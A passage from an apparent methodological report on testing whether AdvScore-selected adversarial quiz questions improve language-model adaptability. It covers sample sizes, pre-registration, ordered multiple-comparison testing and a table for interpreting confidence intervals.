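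The third outcome is the gap between human and model success rates, measured with new people and with models released after the writing ends. Testing later models shows whether the writers found lasting weaknesses or only quirks of the models they saw while writing. The gap is a better outcome than AdvScore because the first group was aiming for a high AdvScore and may have learned to exploit its formula. Invalid questions should count as a gap of zero, so that a group can't look successful by writing a few good questions among many invalid ones.

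Writers differ a lot in skill, so the number of writers matters more than the number of questions. Suppose half of all submissions are valid without live scores and the organisers want to detect a rise to 60%. If the questions were independent, they would need about 385 questions per group. If each writer submits 20 questions and r is 0.1, they would need about 1,120 per group, which means 56 writers per group and 168 in all, compared with five in AdvQA.

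### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

The organisers should publish their rules before training starts. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) recommends committing to the number of questions, the assumed value of d, the significance level and the chance of detection. Afterwards, the researchers report, for each model, how many questions only that model got right, so readers can check the assumption about d. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

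The plan should also include the exact wording of the prompt. Zhuang and colleagues found that changing the wording moved MMLU scores by 2 to 10 points, though some of that movement was probably noise because they used only 50 questions.

The main result would be how far the AdvScore set beats the shuffled set on new domains when both have the same number of questions. Treating the comparisons with all four other sets as equally important would require about 42% more questions under a simple correction for multiple tests. The organisers can avoid the extra questions by testing the comparisons in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that is not statistically significant. They could start with the shuffled set, followed by the raw-gap, fooled and ordinary sets.

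Suppose the smallest worthwhile gain is 3 points. The table shows how to interpret the 95% confidence interval for the AdvScore set's lead over the shuffled set.

| New adversarial questions | New domains | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Any result | Whole interval above zero | The score improves adaptability, provided that ordinary questions rule out a loss of 3 points |
| Whole interval above zero | Whole interval below 3 points, and includes zero | Narrow learning only |
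| Whole interval below 3 points, and includes zero | Whole interval below 3 points, and includes zero | No worthwhile benefit, so the claim fails in this setting |
| Any result | Whole interval below zero | The score harms adaptability |
| Any result | Interval includes both zero and 3 points | Inconclusive |

A gain on the real task would make the first conclusion much stronger. If the model improves on new domains but results on the real task rule out a 3-point gain, the developers should claim only that the model is better at quizzes on unfamiliar subjects. A clear loss on new adversarial questions, combined with no worthwhile gain on new domains, would also count against the score.

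The trial refutes the claim only if the interval excludes a 3-point gain. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small trial would often miss a real effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain also has an 80% chance of excluding one if the true effect is zero, so the sizes above work for both purposes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about tests of whether two models perform equally well. A large enough sample makes such a test informative but doesn't guarantee that the models will pass it.

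The other training sets help explain the result. If the AdvScore and raw-gap sets both beat the shuffled set and the trial rules out a 3-point difference between them, developers could use the simple subtraction and skip the IRT fit. If all the adversarial sets, including the shuffled one, beat ordinary questions by the same amount, the benefit comes from adversarial writing in general. If the AdvScore set beats the other sets of the same size but loses to 44,000 ordinary questions that cost the same, the score identifies better training questions, but the money would be better spent on a larger number of ordinary ones.
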